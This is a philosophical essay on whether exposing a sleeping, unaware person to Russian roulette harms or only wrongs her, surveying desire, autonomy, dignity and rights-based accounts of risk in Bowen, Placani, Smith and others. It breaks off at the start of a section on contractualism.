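# The unknowing victim of a gun that never fires, and what the case shows about risk and harm

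## The sleeping victim and the questions the case raises

Philosophers of risk disagree about whether one person can harm or wrong another merely by putting her in danger, when the danger comes to nothing and she never learns of it. Much of the argument uses a story about Russian roulette, the game in which a player loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a head and pulls the trigger. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) presents a version called Roulette, which involves two housemates. Shooter walks into Target's room while Target is asleep and plays one round on her. By luck, no bullet fires. Shooter is satisfied and never plays again. The version discussed here adds that Target never learns what happened.

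Each detail takes away something that would otherwise explain, too easily, what is bad about the night. The chamber is empty, so Target has no wound. She is asleep, so she feels no fear. The secrecy matters more than it may seem to. If Shooter confessed the next morning, Bowen points out, Target might well be distressed. She might fear a second visit, buy a lock, spend her nights at friends' houses or move out. Those would be harms in anyone's book, but they would flow from the confession, and someone in exactly the same danger might escape them all. Bowen therefore sets them aside, and a secret that Shooter keeps for ever rules them out. Finally, Shooter plays only once, so Target is not living under a continuing threat. (Whether anybody would feel safe with such a housemate is another matter. The story simply fixes that there is no second round.)

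The case involves only a one in six chance of death and a click that nobody but Shooter hears. Most people still think that something morally serious happened. Bowen starts from that agreement without arguing for it, and so does Smith (2024) in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, where A plays the game on B, who is "asleep or otherwise unaware".

### A pulled trigger, a pointed gun and an empty gun

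Two neighbouring cases look like Roulette and differ from it in ways that matter later.

Suppose Shooter loads the revolver, points it at the sleeping Target, then changes her mind and goes back to bed. Target survives because of Shooter's decision, whereas in Roulette Target survived because of where the cylinder stopped, after Shooter had done everything the killing required of her. Rowe illustrates the difference in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) with a case he calls Deadly Bingo. Beth wires a loaded gun to a lottery machine holding twenty balls and points it at Adam, who is sitting unsuspecting on a park bench. The gun will fire if ball number 13 comes out. Rowe holds that there is no risk to Adam until Beth switches the machine on. That seems too strong for a gun in somebody's hand, since the holder's finger could slip or she could change her mind again. But that risk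 depends on what the holder does next, and in Roulette Shooter had nothing left to do.

Suppose instead that the gun is empty. Shooter pulls the trigger, the hammer clicks, and Target's body undergoes exactly what it does in Roulette, but she would have survived wherever the cylinder stopped. Rowe describes a similar case in which Beth means to load one bullet and reasonably believes she has, but has in fact loaded a blank. Given her evidence, she has a one in six chance of killing Adam, though the actual chance is zero. Roulette lies between the pointed gun and the empty one, because Shooter pulls the trigger and the cylinder does hold a bullet, but not in the chamber the hammer strikes.

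### Acting wrongly, wronging and harming

People who hear the story tend to react with outrage that combines three separate judgements: that Shooter acted wrongly, that Shooter wronged Target, and that Shooter harmed Target. Some of these judgements can be true while others are false.

Almost nobody in the debate denies that Shooter acted wrongly, meaning that she ought not to have done what she did, all things considered. The disagreement is over why it was wrong. Maheshwari (2024) makes this point in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* about a version in which Bill puts a loaded gun to the head of a sleeping man, Joe, "just for fun".

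One person wrongs another when she breaches a duty that she owes to that particular person, who then has a complaint of her own. If Shooter owed it to Target not to play, then Target has a grievance against her, even though Target will never know it. An act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Someone who smashes the last fossil of its kind, found on land that nobody owns, may act very badly without giving any individual a personal complaint. Smith thinks that the roulette victim would regard the game as a violation of his rights, not merely as impermissible, and he lists some signs that the victim would be correct. No amount of pleasure could justify the game. The victim or a bystander could use force to stop it, perhaps extreme force. And without some strong reason or excuse, the player could deserve severe punishment. Smith presents these signs only as defeasible evidence that the game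 infringes the victim's rights, and none of them is evidence that the victim ended up worse off.

Harm often occurs without wrongdoing, and it need not even involve an agent. In Bowen's example, a tree that falls on a person in a storm harms her but does not wrong her. Similarly, a person who justifiably fights off an attacker harms the attacker without wronging him. The open question in Roulette is whether someone can be wronged without being harmed.

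Culpability, the degree to which an agent deserves blame for what she chose given what she believed, varies separately from all three. If Shooter had honestly and reasonably believed that the revolver was a toy, Target would have been in the same danger, but Shooter would deserve little or no blame. Culpability also depends on motive. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, describes a drag race organiser who puts obstacles on the course to make the race more exciting. He intends the extra danger, but an injury would devastate him. Placani distinguishes him from people who raise the danger in order to do harm, and limits her own argument to them. Rowe's Beth, who wants Adam dead, is one of these people. Shooter, on the natural reading, is closer to the race organiser, since she is attracted by the game. A verdict on Beth therefore does not automatically apply to Shooter, although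 the two cases are often discussed together.

### Harm and risk

Philosophers define harm in several ways, and two definitions are central to this debate. On the comparative account, which Bowen adopts, an event harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off, all things considered, than she would have been if it had not occurred. In Roulette, nobody would notice any difference between the life Target goes on to lead and the life she would have led if Shooter had stayed in her own room. On the setback account, which comes from Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of criminal law, a harm is a setback to a legitimate interest. Feinberg counts among these interests the basic conditions of a decent life, such as physical health and freedom from coercion. So Shooter harmed Target, on this account, if Target had a legitimate interest in, say, being safe from lethal danger and that one round set this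 interest back.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the comparative account specifies how to measure a harm but not what makes a life go well. Somebody who thinks that safety is itself part of a good life can accept the comparative account and still conclude that Target lost something that night. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) also describes non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off constitutes harm. These do not obviously support the claim that the sleeper was harmed, since the sleeper seems to be neither worse off nor badly off.

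For most of these writers, a risk is a probability of harm. Those who think that exposure to a risk can itself be harmful call this harm risk-harm, to distinguish it from outcome-harm, the harm a person suffers if the risk comes true. In Roulette, the outcome-harm would have been Target's death, and the dispute is over whether she suffered any risk-harm even though the gun didn't fire.

A pure risk is one that does not lead to the harm in question and of which the person exposed is unaware. The roulette case is a pure risk of death if the victim never finds out. Rowe uses the term this way, but Maheshwari requires only that the harm not occur. A pure risk need not be imposed by anyone. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), gives the example of a woman whose heart condition could kill her under enough stress. She never meets such stress, never discovers the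 condition, and dies of something else. If pure risks are harmful as such, then her heart harmed her, so the example is a useful test of how far anyone is willing to take the idea.

"Probability" can also mean two different things here. Evidence-relative risk is the probability of harm given the evidence available to someone, usually the agent or a reasonable person in her position. Anyone who had watched Shooter load one bullet and spin the cylinder would put Target's chance of dying at one in six, while a witness who had also seen the cylinder stop at an empty chamber would put it at zero. Objective risk is the probability fixed by facts in the world, whatever anyone believes. Writers on this subject mostly understand it as a frequency: in a long run of rounds like Shooter's, about one in six would end with a shot. When Beth loads her blank, the evidence-relative risk to Adam is one in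 six, but the objective risk is zero. Much of the later argument depends on which kind of risk a writer has in mind, and some arguments that seem decisive against one do not apply to the other.

### Why it matters whether the sleeper was harmed

Bowen gives three reasons why it matters whether we call what Shooter did harm, even if everyone agrees that it was terrible. All three come from how moral and political philosophers already use the concept of harm.

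John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's conduct only if that conduct would harm others, and Feinberg held that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. If Shooter harmed Target, the case for stopping people like her is simple. Otherwise, a follower of Mill has to explain what entitles anyone to interfere.

They also use harm to measure the stringency of a right, meaning how much it takes to override it. A right against torture is more stringent than a right against a slap, plausibly because torture is so much worse for the person who suffers it. Target's right not to have Shooter play roulette on her seems very stringent. But if the round did her no harm, her right has zero stringency by this measure.

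The third use is in limiting defensive force. Most theories hold that a defender may inflict harm only in proportion to the harm she averts. If a visitor can stop Shooter only by breaking her arm, the broken arm looks disproportionate, because the chamber is empty and the visitor averts no harm if risk itself is not a harm. Shooter would then keep her own right not to be hurt and might be entitled to fight back, which hardly anyone would accept. One could reply that the visitor cannot see into the cylinder, and that proportion should depend on what she has reason to believe. Bowen allows that there are replies to all three of his points, and claims only that theorising would be easier if risk were harmful.

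Smith notes that a man who makes toast imposes some risk, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. If every risk were a harm, the state would have a reason to stop him from making toast, though a very weak one. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the general difficulty a "scope problem". A principle that treats harm to others as a reason for coercion stays liberal only if not too much counts as harm.

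Courts face the same choice in practice. A negligence claimant must prove actual harm, and exposure to risk is not enough, however foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was. Adar and Perry (2022) call this one of the field's most basic rules and challenge it in *Negligence Without Harm*. Rowe points out that many more acts would call for compensation if risk were itself a harm. By contrast, Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that merely raising a frequency should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability presupposes harm.

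### From Thomson to the present

The modern discussion goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", which most writers cite from her 1986 collection, although MIT's list of her publications dates its first appearance to 1983. Thomson described an agent who imposes a risk each time she acts but may never cause the bad outcome, and later writers took the term "pure risk" from that essay. She later came to think that people have no right against risk as such, though she saw the attraction of the idea. Stephen Perry (not the Ronen Perry of *Negligence Without Harm*) wrote about the connection between risk, harm and responsibility in tort law in 1995, and Placani treats him as the leading defender of the view that a risk might be a wrong but cannot be a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Finkelstein argued that it is, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks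 they do not want. Others agreed with her conclusion but looked for a better basis. Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), based it on autonomy, and Placani based it on dignity. In *What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019), Parr and Slavny objected to both the harm and autonomy explanations, and Rowe and Bowen later argued at length against the idea that risk is harmful. Stefánsson has defended the idea against Rowe, and Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has revived the appeal to unwanted risk while conceding that the position is widely unpopular. Smith has tried to work out what a right against risk would protect people from, and Maheshwari has argued that the wrongness of risking a killing derives from the wrongness of killing.

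The discussion so far yields three positions on Roulette. The first is that Shooter harmed Target, because exposure to a grave risk is itself a loss to the person exposed, even when nothing comes of it and she never knows. The second is that Shooter did not harm Target but did wrong her, which gives Target a complaint of her own. The third is that Shooter neither harmed nor wronged Target, and the fault lies wholly in Shooter and in what she was willing to do.

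## The view that the sleeper is harmed

Anyone who says that Shooter harmed Target has to say what Target lost. She kept her life, her health and her night's sleep, and because Shooter keeps the secret, she wasn't upset the next morning. Defenders of the view therefore look for something that a person can lose without noticing. Finkelstein says Target lost the satisfaction of a desire, Oberdiek a safe option, and Placani a kind of respect. All three adopt Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. Their claims also fit the comparative account, as long as what Target lost is part of what makes a life go well.

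### A desire to be out of danger

Finkelstein relies on an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. This interest comes from most people's preference not to be in danger, and imposing such a risk on them damages it and so lowers their welfare. On Rowe's account of the reasoning, we benefit when our preferences are satisfied and are harmed when they are thwarted. People prefer not to face a chance of harm, so a chance of harm is already a loss. In one of Finkelstein's examples, a man flies passengers in a plane with an engine he has neglected to repair. During the flight, they belong to a group that dies more often than people in sound planes do. They would prefer to be in the safer group, so they are worse off even if the plane lands safely.

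Applied to Roulette, the argument is that Target wanted nobody to point a loaded revolver at her head and pull the trigger, and Shooter did it anyway. It doesn't matter that Target was asleep, because people don't stop wanting their children to be well when they fall asleep, and Bowen counts the desires a person would have if asked as her actual desires. The argument works on any theory on which unmet desires make a life go at least somewhat worse, not just on the extreme theory that getting what one wants is all there is to a good life.

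Critics first asked whether this account concerns a person's actual desires or the desires she would have if she knew all the facts. Stephen Perry objected that if actual desires matter, a risk would not harm someone who prefers danger. Oberdiek also thought actual desires a poor guide to a person's good, because people often want things that are bad for them. A man might want cherry pie, for example, without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. But if fully informed desires matter, Oberdiek argued, risk disappears, because someone who knows all the facts knows that the chamber is empty and has no reason to mind a gun that will not fire.

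Bowen ultimately rejects the account but defends it against these objections. The account implies that someone who doesn't mind a danger loses nothing by it, which is the right result on a theory that ties a good life to a person's own attitudes. The pie is good for the allergic man in one respect, because he wanted it, but bad for him overall, because the reaction will frustrate many of his other desires. He would be even worse off if he ate the pie and had the reaction without ever wanting it. Being fully informed about one's situation beforehand differs from knowing how it will turn out. A Target who knew about the bullet, the six chambers and the spin would still object to the round. But if the world is deterministic, complete knowledge of the spin would reveal where the cylinder stops, so Bowen suggests asking instead what a reasonably informed person would want.

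Bowen's own objection concerns why people want to be out of danger. We want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. In a case Bowen borrows from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan hopes for snow in the mountains only because he wants to ski there. The snow comes, but he never goes skiing, so the snow seems to have done him no good. In a second case, a woman wants an apple. In one version it hangs within reach. In the other it hangs higher, so she also wants a ladder, and luckily finds one nearby. If every satisfied desire improved a life, the extra desire would make her better off when she needed the ladder, which is absurd.

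Bowen concludes that only desires for things wanted for their own sake affect how well a life goes. Target wants guns kept away from her head because she does not want to be shot, and nobody shot her. Dan's case is different because his desire was fulfilled without benefiting him. A closer parallel to Target, who lost nothing when her desire was frustrated, would be a skier who hopes for snow, gets none, and has a splendid day on an artificial slope. It would be strange to say that the lack of snow harmed him.

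Bowen argues that it would be odd to want to be out of danger for its own sake. He imagines Bloggs, who would receive enough compensation for a certain injury that she does not care whether she suffers it. The payment also covers any anxiety and any dislike of gambling. If Bloggs still wanted not to be at risk of the injury, it is hard to see why. The example is persuasive for a sprained wrist but less so for Roulette, since nobody can compensate Target for being dead. Many people would also mind, for its own sake, somebody gambling with their life for fun, and there is nothing odd about that. But they would mind what Shooter did and why, and would not feel the same about an equal danger from a faulty boiler. A defender who relies on this desire is therefore close to Placani's view.

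Bowen accepts that a few people may want safety for its own sake, and that a risk could then harm them. He thinks this helps the defender little, because Shooter would have harmed a housemate who valued safety itself but not one who simply wanted to go on living, though she did the same thing to both. Saying that everyone *should* want safety for its own sake doesn't help either, since that assumes the point in dispute.

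Zhou has since defended the desire account, arguing that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm. Zhou considers the most formidable objection to be that there is no such thing as risk-harm, a broader claim than the point about the skier. The defence builds on Zhou's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022). Most accounts of harm compare a person's life with what it would have been otherwise, but in the thesis a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. It also treats risk as simply a probability, and wellbeing as depending on desires. On these assumptions, Target was worse off with the gun at her head than she had been an hour earlier, because she no longer had the safety she wanted.

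None of this answers the skier example. A baseline provides a comparison for Target's wellbeing, and a definition of risk specifies what Shooter exposed her to, but Bowen denies that the unmet desire affects her wellbeing at all. To answer him, a defender has to either count desires for mere means and explain away the ladder example, or show that people commonly want safety for its own sake. Zhou concludes only that people exposed to unwanted risks *can* suffer harm. Bowen partly concedes this, and it could be true even if Shooter did not harm a Target who only wanted not to die.

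### A safe option

Oberdiek bases his argument on the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy rather than on what Target wanted. On Raz's theory, a person leads her own life only if she has an adequate range of worthwhile options. Oberdiek argues that danger can shrink that range. If someone hides a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on the trap or knows about it. With enough traps, they would have nowhere safe to go. He calls this loss a nonmaterial harm, to distinguish it from injury and distress.

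This makes better sense of Dan's snow, which does seem worth something if we think of it as giving him the chance to ski. Bowen grants this, and his case Two Doors presents the autonomy account at its most plausible. Chooser faces two doors, A and B, each leading to something valuable. Without her knowledge, Locker locks door B. Chooser walks through door A and gets what she chose. If a choice is autonomous only when the chooser has real alternatives, Locker made hers less autonomous. If autonomy is also part of wellbeing, he harmed her.

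Both conditions are open to dispute. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter to wellbeing, would say that Chooser lost nothing. Bowen also builds a view from the work of Serena Olsaretti on which Chooser's autonomy depends on why she chose as she did. She would lack autonomy if she had taken door A because she had no acceptable alternative, but she thought she had one, so her ignorance of the lock would protect her autonomy. Bowen makes a similar point about Stephen John's suggestion that risk harms people by undermining their ability to make reasonable plans. A person can enjoy the benefits of planning as long as she believes she is safe, and Target had no reason to doubt it.

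Even if we accept both conditions, it is hard to say which option Shooter took away. One candidate is a safe night in Target's own bed, and Bowen allows that Shooter may have spoiled Target's choice to go to sleep. But Target made that choice before Shooter came in, and she was not choosing anything when the hammer fell. The loss also seems much too small. A housemate who secretly let down the tyres of Target's bicycle for the night would have taken away an option too. Strictly, Raz's theory requires only an adequate range of options, which a person can still have after losing one. A defender could reply that every lost option reduces autonomy to some extent, but then letting down the tyres would also reduce it.

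The other candidate is everything Target might do with the rest of her life, which a bullet would have ended. Bowen tests this idea by adding a second stage to Two Doors. Door A now leads to a choice between A1 and A2, and door B to a choice between B1 and B2. Locker locks door B, and Chooser goes through door A and picks between A1 and A2. Her first choice may not have been autonomous, but her second surely is, since otherwise a single interference would undermine the autonomy of every later choice. Target is in the same position when she wakes up, because Shooter risked taking away all her later choices but took none. A defender of the account could insist that a risk of losing one's options is already a loss of autonomy, but that is what the account was supposed to prove. Without that claim, the account oddly implies that Locker harmed Chooser but Shooter did not harm Target.

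Babies are a further difficulty. A newborn makes no autonomous choices, so Shooter could not have reduced her autonomy by playing the same round over a cot. Killing the baby would rob her of an autonomous life later, but in this story she survives and goes on to have one. Bowen makes the same point about people with severe mental disabilities and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. Playing roulette on any of them is clearly a serious matter. (The desire account has similar trouble, since a newborn has no desires about risk.)

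Oberdiek could reply that he never claimed every risk curtails autonomy, and that his view requires only that some do. He concedes that a trap in a remote forest does nothing to him in his working life in the city, but Target faced the risk at home in bed. He also thinks that autonomy covers the ways people choose to be as well as the things they choose to do, a distinction he borrows from the economist Amartya Sen. Sleeping safely at home might count as a way of being, which Target could lose while asleep.

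For babies, he could draw on Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future, which adults must protect until she is old enough to use it. This gives a newborn a stake in her options now. But her future, like Target's, stayed open when the chamber turned out to be empty, and the idea doesn't cover an old man with advanced dementia. The appeal to ways of being is more promising because it fits a sleeper. However, it treats safety itself as what Target lost and depends little on her options.

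### An affront to dignity

Placani found it odd to explain something as egregious as Russian roulette by counting the victim's options. On her account, people have an interest in dignity, which requires others to respect their inherent moral worth. Intentionally endangering someone without her consent can undermine her moral status as an agent, which sets back her interest in dignity. The setback occurs when the victim is exposed to the danger, so it remains even if the chamber is empty. The account also covers a sleeping victim, if it is possible to treat a sleeping person with contempt. A newborn is not yet an agent, so the account covers her only if what matters is respect for her moral worth rather than for her agency.

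Placani's account comes closer than the others to what outrages people about the story. Shooter used Target's life as the stake in a game and gave her no say. Bowen, though, thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. In his view, playing roulette on someone is disrespectful because people owe it to one another not to impose such risks. If he is right, the disrespect presupposes that Shooter breached a duty to Target, so it cannot explain why that duty exists.

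A defender of Placani's view could try to describe the disrespect without mentioning any duty. Shooter gave Target's life less weight than a moment's amusement, and one might think that contemptuous whatever duties people have. Alternatively, the defender could accept Bowen's view that the wrong explains the harm. Rowe reads Placani as saying that the risk harms its victim because imposing it is wrongful, and Bowen's objection does not refute that. Target would still have suffered a harm, but we would need some other account of why Shooter wronged her. The harm would also be little use to a follower of Mill, who wants to use harm to decide which conduct society may restrict. If every act that wrongs someone harms her for that very reason, harm cannot distinguish some of those wrongs from others.

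Rowe himself objects that, on this view, the danger plays no part in the harm. He returns to the case of Beth and her blank, where Beth acts as though she were entitled to gamble with Adam's life and affronts his dignity whether or not he has any real chance of dying. So if her act harms Adam, the risk is not what harms him. The objection matters a good deal for the question of whether *risk* is harmful, but less for whether Shooter harmed Target, because a harm that comes from the contempt in an act is still a harm.

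Placani's account also requires the danger to come from a person. Suppose a rotten branch hangs over Target's tent all night and by luck does not fall. She may have been in as much danger as in Roulette, but a branch cannot disrespect anyone, so it did her no harm of this kind. Bowen finds this strange, since a tree can harm a person whether it falls in the wind or somebody drops it on her. He notices a similar oddity about justified risks. If a visitor shoots at Shooter to save Target, he shows Shooter no disrespect, so on Placani's account a shot that misses does not harm Shooter, though one that hits plainly does.

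Placani's best reply is that her theory covers only intentional risks to which the victim has not consented. Only people can offend against someone's dignity. Being spat on by a stranger is degrading in a way that being rained on is not, even if the face ends up equally wet. The branch example counts against the claim that risk in itself is harmful, but Placani does not make that claim.

A more awkward problem is that the account may not cover Shooter. Rowe describes the wrong as aiming at harm, but Shooter aims at excitement, like the drag race organiser whom Placani sets aside. A natural response is to count gambling with someone's life for fun as an affront too, since few people would feel more respected as a stake in a game than as an intended victim. But the wider account has to separate risks that show disrespect from those that don't, such as the risks of careful driving. The obvious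 test is which risks people owe it to one another not to impose, and that revives Bowen's complaint about the order of explanation.

### What a defender has to accept

These difficulties suggest a simpler answer, that Target lost her safety. Stefánsson gives this answer in defending the idea that risk can be harmful, and he compares risk to temperature. The temperature can make it unsafe for someone to go for a run, and facts about her heart can likewise set back her interest in safety even if she doesn't know them. Seth Lazar, who writes on the ethics of war, gives one reason to care about this interest: the more a person depends on luck, the less control she has over her life. When Shooter pulled the trigger, Target's survival depended entirely on luck.

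Bowen argues against counting safety as part of wellbeing on the grounds that wellbeing is what people want kept safe, so the definition would refer to itself. A defender can avoid the circle by saying that life and health are what need to be secure, and that having them securely is a further good. But other objections still apply to every version of the view. Bowen asks how to add up the harms when the gun does fire, and Rowe asks when the harm would begin and how a mere probability could interfere with anyone.

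Someone who holds that Shooter harmed Target must accept that a life can go worse, even for a moment, with no change in the person's body, mind or later prospects, and that what Target lost mattered for its own sake. Safety fits this role better than a desire for safety, because its value doesn't depend on why Target wanted it, and better than options, because babies and sleepers can be safe or unsafe too. But this means people can be harmed by losing their safety even when nobody takes it from them. Stefánsson's woman with the undiscovered heart condition would have suffered a harm, perhaps for decades, and so would Target if she ever slept under the rotten branch. Anyone who finds this incredible can appeal to dignity instead, which would mean that only a person could have harmed Target in this way. But then the harm lies in Shooter's contempt, and Shooter would have harmed Target just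 as much by using an empty gun while believing it was loaded.

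## The view that the sleeper is wronged but not harmed

A person can have a complaint without having lost anything. Suppose a neighbour promises to water Target's garden while she is away, then forgets, but it rains all week and the plants do well. Target is no worse off, but the neighbour still failed to do something owed to her. Many philosophers see Roulette the same way. They think Shooter owed it to Target not to gamble with her life, and breached that duty by pulling the trigger, whether or not the gun fired.

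People who hold this view don't have to identify anything that Target lost. But Shooter, unlike the neighbour, made no promise, so they have to explain where Shooter's duty comes from and how far it extends. It is hard to turn the obvious answer, "Don't put other people at risk", into a rule that anyone could live by.

### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest proposal, which Smith calls the Risk Thesis, is that everyone has a right that others not expose her to any risk of harm. Thomson came to reject such a right in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), and an earlier essay of hers, in a passage Maheshwari quotes, had already identified part of the difficulty. She wrote that if there is no bullet under the firing pin, the player does not harm the sleeper, so nobody can argue that the game infringes the sleeper's rights because it harms her. (To infringe a right is to act against it, with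 or without sufficient justification.) The right not to be harmed therefore does not cover Roulette, and a right against risk would have to be a further right with its own limits.

Those limits are hard to set. If the right covers every risk, a man who makes toast infringes his neighbour's right. An obvious fix is to restrict the right to high risks. Smith supposes, for the sake of argument, that it covers only risks above one in 500,000. An ordinary round of Russian roulette is far above that threshold, and making toast is far below it.

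But Shooter can also keep the risk below the threshold. She collects 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, puts a single bullet into one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at Target and pulls the trigger. The chance that she has picked the loaded revolver is one in 100,000, and if she has, the chance that the bullet is under the hammer is one in six. Target's chance of dying is one in 600,000, so the threshold view implies that Shooter infringes no right of hers. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because Shooter can always add revolvers. With about 167 million of them, the risk falls to one in a billion, which is roughly the risk from the toast.

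Few people would accept that Shooter may play this game. Smith finds all the same signs of a rights infringement in it as in the ordinary game, and is inclined to think that even extreme force and severe punishment could still be warranted. One can doubt that last claim, since a visitor who shot Shooter to avert a one in a billion chance of death would do far more damage than he prevented. The argument only needs the weaker claim that playing low-risk roulette on someone is morally very different from making toast next door to her.

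A threshold also gives odd results when one person endangers many. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he tips it into the river, each of the million people downstream has a one in a million chance. If those million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person comes to harm is about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). Yet with the threshold at one in 500,000, he infringes his neighbour's right by using the pond and nobody's right by using the river, which makes the river look like the better choice.

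McCarthy therefore returned to the view that the right covers every risk. He thought this was tolerable because it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill and can save her life only by taking a drug from another person's stockpile infringes the owner's rights but does nothing wrong. McCarthy thought making toast was similar, because the reasons for making it outweigh the very small burden on the neighbour. Smith replies that wanting toast is hardly like needing a drug to stay alive, and that the right is weak if such a trivial reason can outweigh it.

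McCarthy also has to explain why playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast if both infringe the same right. Developing a suggestion of Thomson's, he answers that the roulette player intends to impose a risk and the toast-maker doesn't. Smith gives two good counterexamples. In the first, a man whose toaster is broken accepts a slice of toast in return for playing low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He only wants toast, but he behaves hardly better than a man who plays for the thrill. In the second, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster purely to expose his neighbour to a minute danger. He is a nasty character, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, we would side with the man with the toaster.

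Whether the activity is a normal or valuable part of social life doesn't seem to matter either, although Robert Nozick suggested in the 1970s that it does. Making toast would not become as bad as roulette if hardly anybody owned a toaster, and roulette would not become much better if a village made it a tradition. The difference has to be something about the danger other than its probability.

### A nearby world in which the gun fires

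Bowen mentions one way to explain why Shooter acted wrongly without saying that she harmed Target. People's rights and duties may depend on the evidence. On the best evidence, Shooter had a one in six chance of killing Target and nothing to gain by it, so she acted wrongly relative to that evidence. He then sketches an alternative that depends on facts about how things could have gone rather than on anyone's evidence.

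The sketch uses the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things might have been. A world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. Bowen borrows an illustration from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a breath of wind would have knocked the second ball off, so it was in danger the whole time, unlike the first. Target in Roulette is like the ball on the cone, because she would be dead if the cylinder had turned a little further.

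Bowen builds this into a theory on which rights protect the wellbeing of the people who hold them. Target can have a right under this theory even though her wellbeing did not suffer, because Bowen's Safety Condition takes close worlds into account. Applied to Roulette, it says that Target can have a right that Shooter not play only if, in at least one close world, Shooter's playing leaves Target worse off than she would be if Shooter refrained. The difference must also be serious enough to put Shooter under a duty. Roulette meets both requirements because in a close world Shooter shoots Target in the head. Shooter therefore violates Target's right in the actual world too, where the hammer strikes an empty chamber.

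This avoids several of the problems with the view that Target was harmed. It doesn't matter whether Target wanted safety for its own sake, or whether she was making any choices at the time. A newborn and an old man with dementia both have a wellbeing to protect. The condition also explains why Target's right is so stringent, since the harm in the nearby world is death.

It also seems to separate low-risk roulette from toast, although Bowen does not discuss that comparison. Closeness is different from probability, so an unlikely outcome can still be close. A person who misses a lottery jackpot by one digit was very unlikely to win, but a world in which she wins differs by only one digit. Likewise, with 100,000 revolvers on the floor, Shooter's hand only had to land on another gun. By contrast, the toast could kill someone only if the wiring were faulty, something nearby caught fire, and the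 man failed to put it out or raise the alarm.

Still, some acceptable activities come very close to disaster. A careful driver who passes a cyclist on a country lane could kill her with a small twitch of the wheel. If a world in which that happens is close, the driver meets the same condition as Shooter. Bowen can answer that the Safety Condition is only a necessary condition for having a right, and that the cyclist might lack a right against the driver for another reason, such as the importance of letting people use the roads. But then that reason distinguishes the driver from Shooter, and we still need to know what it is. The verdicts may also depend on facts that nobody could know. If the toaster has a hidden frayed wire that is about to spark, its owner may infringe his neighbour's right by making breakfast. A Shooter who has unknowingly loaded a blank may infringe nobody's right if no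 world with a live round is close enough. Someone who separates rights from blame can accept these verdicts, but they differ from what most people think they owe each other.

### Whether the shot would need explaining

Smith measures danger differently, ignoring the number of revolvers. If you heard that a man had died because his neighbour made toast, you would ask how that happened and expect to hear about bad wiring or a gas leak. You wouldn't need to ask if you heard that he had died because his neighbour played Russian roulette on him, even if the neighbour had chosen from 100,000 revolvers. The bullet had to be somewhere, and the chamber under the hammer was as normal a place for it as any other.

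On Smith's account, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it requires an explanation beyond the action itself. A rare outcome can therefore be normal. A particular set of winning lottery numbers almost never comes up, but when it does, it needs no special explanation, because some set had to. Smith imagines ranking possible worlds, with the most normal at zero, the next most normal at one, and so on. How abnormal it would be for an action to harm somebody is the difference in rank between the most normal worlds in which it harms her and the most normal worlds in which anyone performs the action at all. In Roulette the difference is zero, because Target dies in some of the most normal worlds in which Shooter plays.

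On this proposal, the right against risk is a right that others not act in ways that make harm to us less abnormal than some threshold. Shooter infringes this right however many revolvers she uses, and the toast-maker does not. Smith keeps probability as a second measure of risk. He thinks both measures capture something people mean by "risk", and probability explains why doubling the number of revolvers makes the game less bad.

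His measure also changes what we should say about the river. Harm can be improbable for each person but probable for the group. But if it would be normal for someone downstream to come to harm, it would be normal for at least one particular person to, because any world in which someone is harmed is a world in which a particular person is. When people drink from the river in the usual way and the amount of chemical reaching each of them varies by chance, the man who uses the river plays a kind of low-risk roulette on a million people. He infringes a million rights, whereas he would infringe one if he used the pond.

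Suppose there is a high fence along the river and the authorities prosecute trespassers. To swallow the chemical, someone would have to break the rules and climb over, which would call for an explanation. With enough people downstream, there might still be a 64 per cent chance that someone does. Smith accepts the awkward consequence that the man could still infringe no rights by using the river and one by using the pond, which would make the river morally preferable. He suggests that people who can't accept this should stop trying to derive the result from individual rights alone. He also mentions the possibility of recognising two rights, one against probable harms and one against normal harms, but that would not help here, since each person's probability of harm is still only one in a million.

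Everyday activities that inherently involve chance may be a bigger problem. Suppose someone with a slight cold takes a crowded bus in January, and another passenger catches it and dies because she is old and frail. Her death would need little explanation, so taking the bus starts to look like roulette. Smith could say that the passenger's frailty is an extra factor, like the gas leak. But the answer then depends on how much of the situation we count as part of the action, and he admits that a complete theory would need a principled way to decide this.

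Smith is also tentative about why anyone should have a right specifically against normal harms, but he points to a link with responsibility. If the toast kills the neighbour, the man who made the toast is less responsible because of the faulty wiring or the gas leak. If low-risk roulette kills Target, Shooter is fully responsible, even though the odds were in her favour. This explains why Shooter could not have blamed bad luck, but it does less to explain why she owed it to Target in particular not to play.

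### What Target may expect of Shooter

Contractualists start from what people owe each other. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, Shooter may not play, because it would obviously be reasonable for Target to object to a principle that lets people play roulette on their sleeping housemates.

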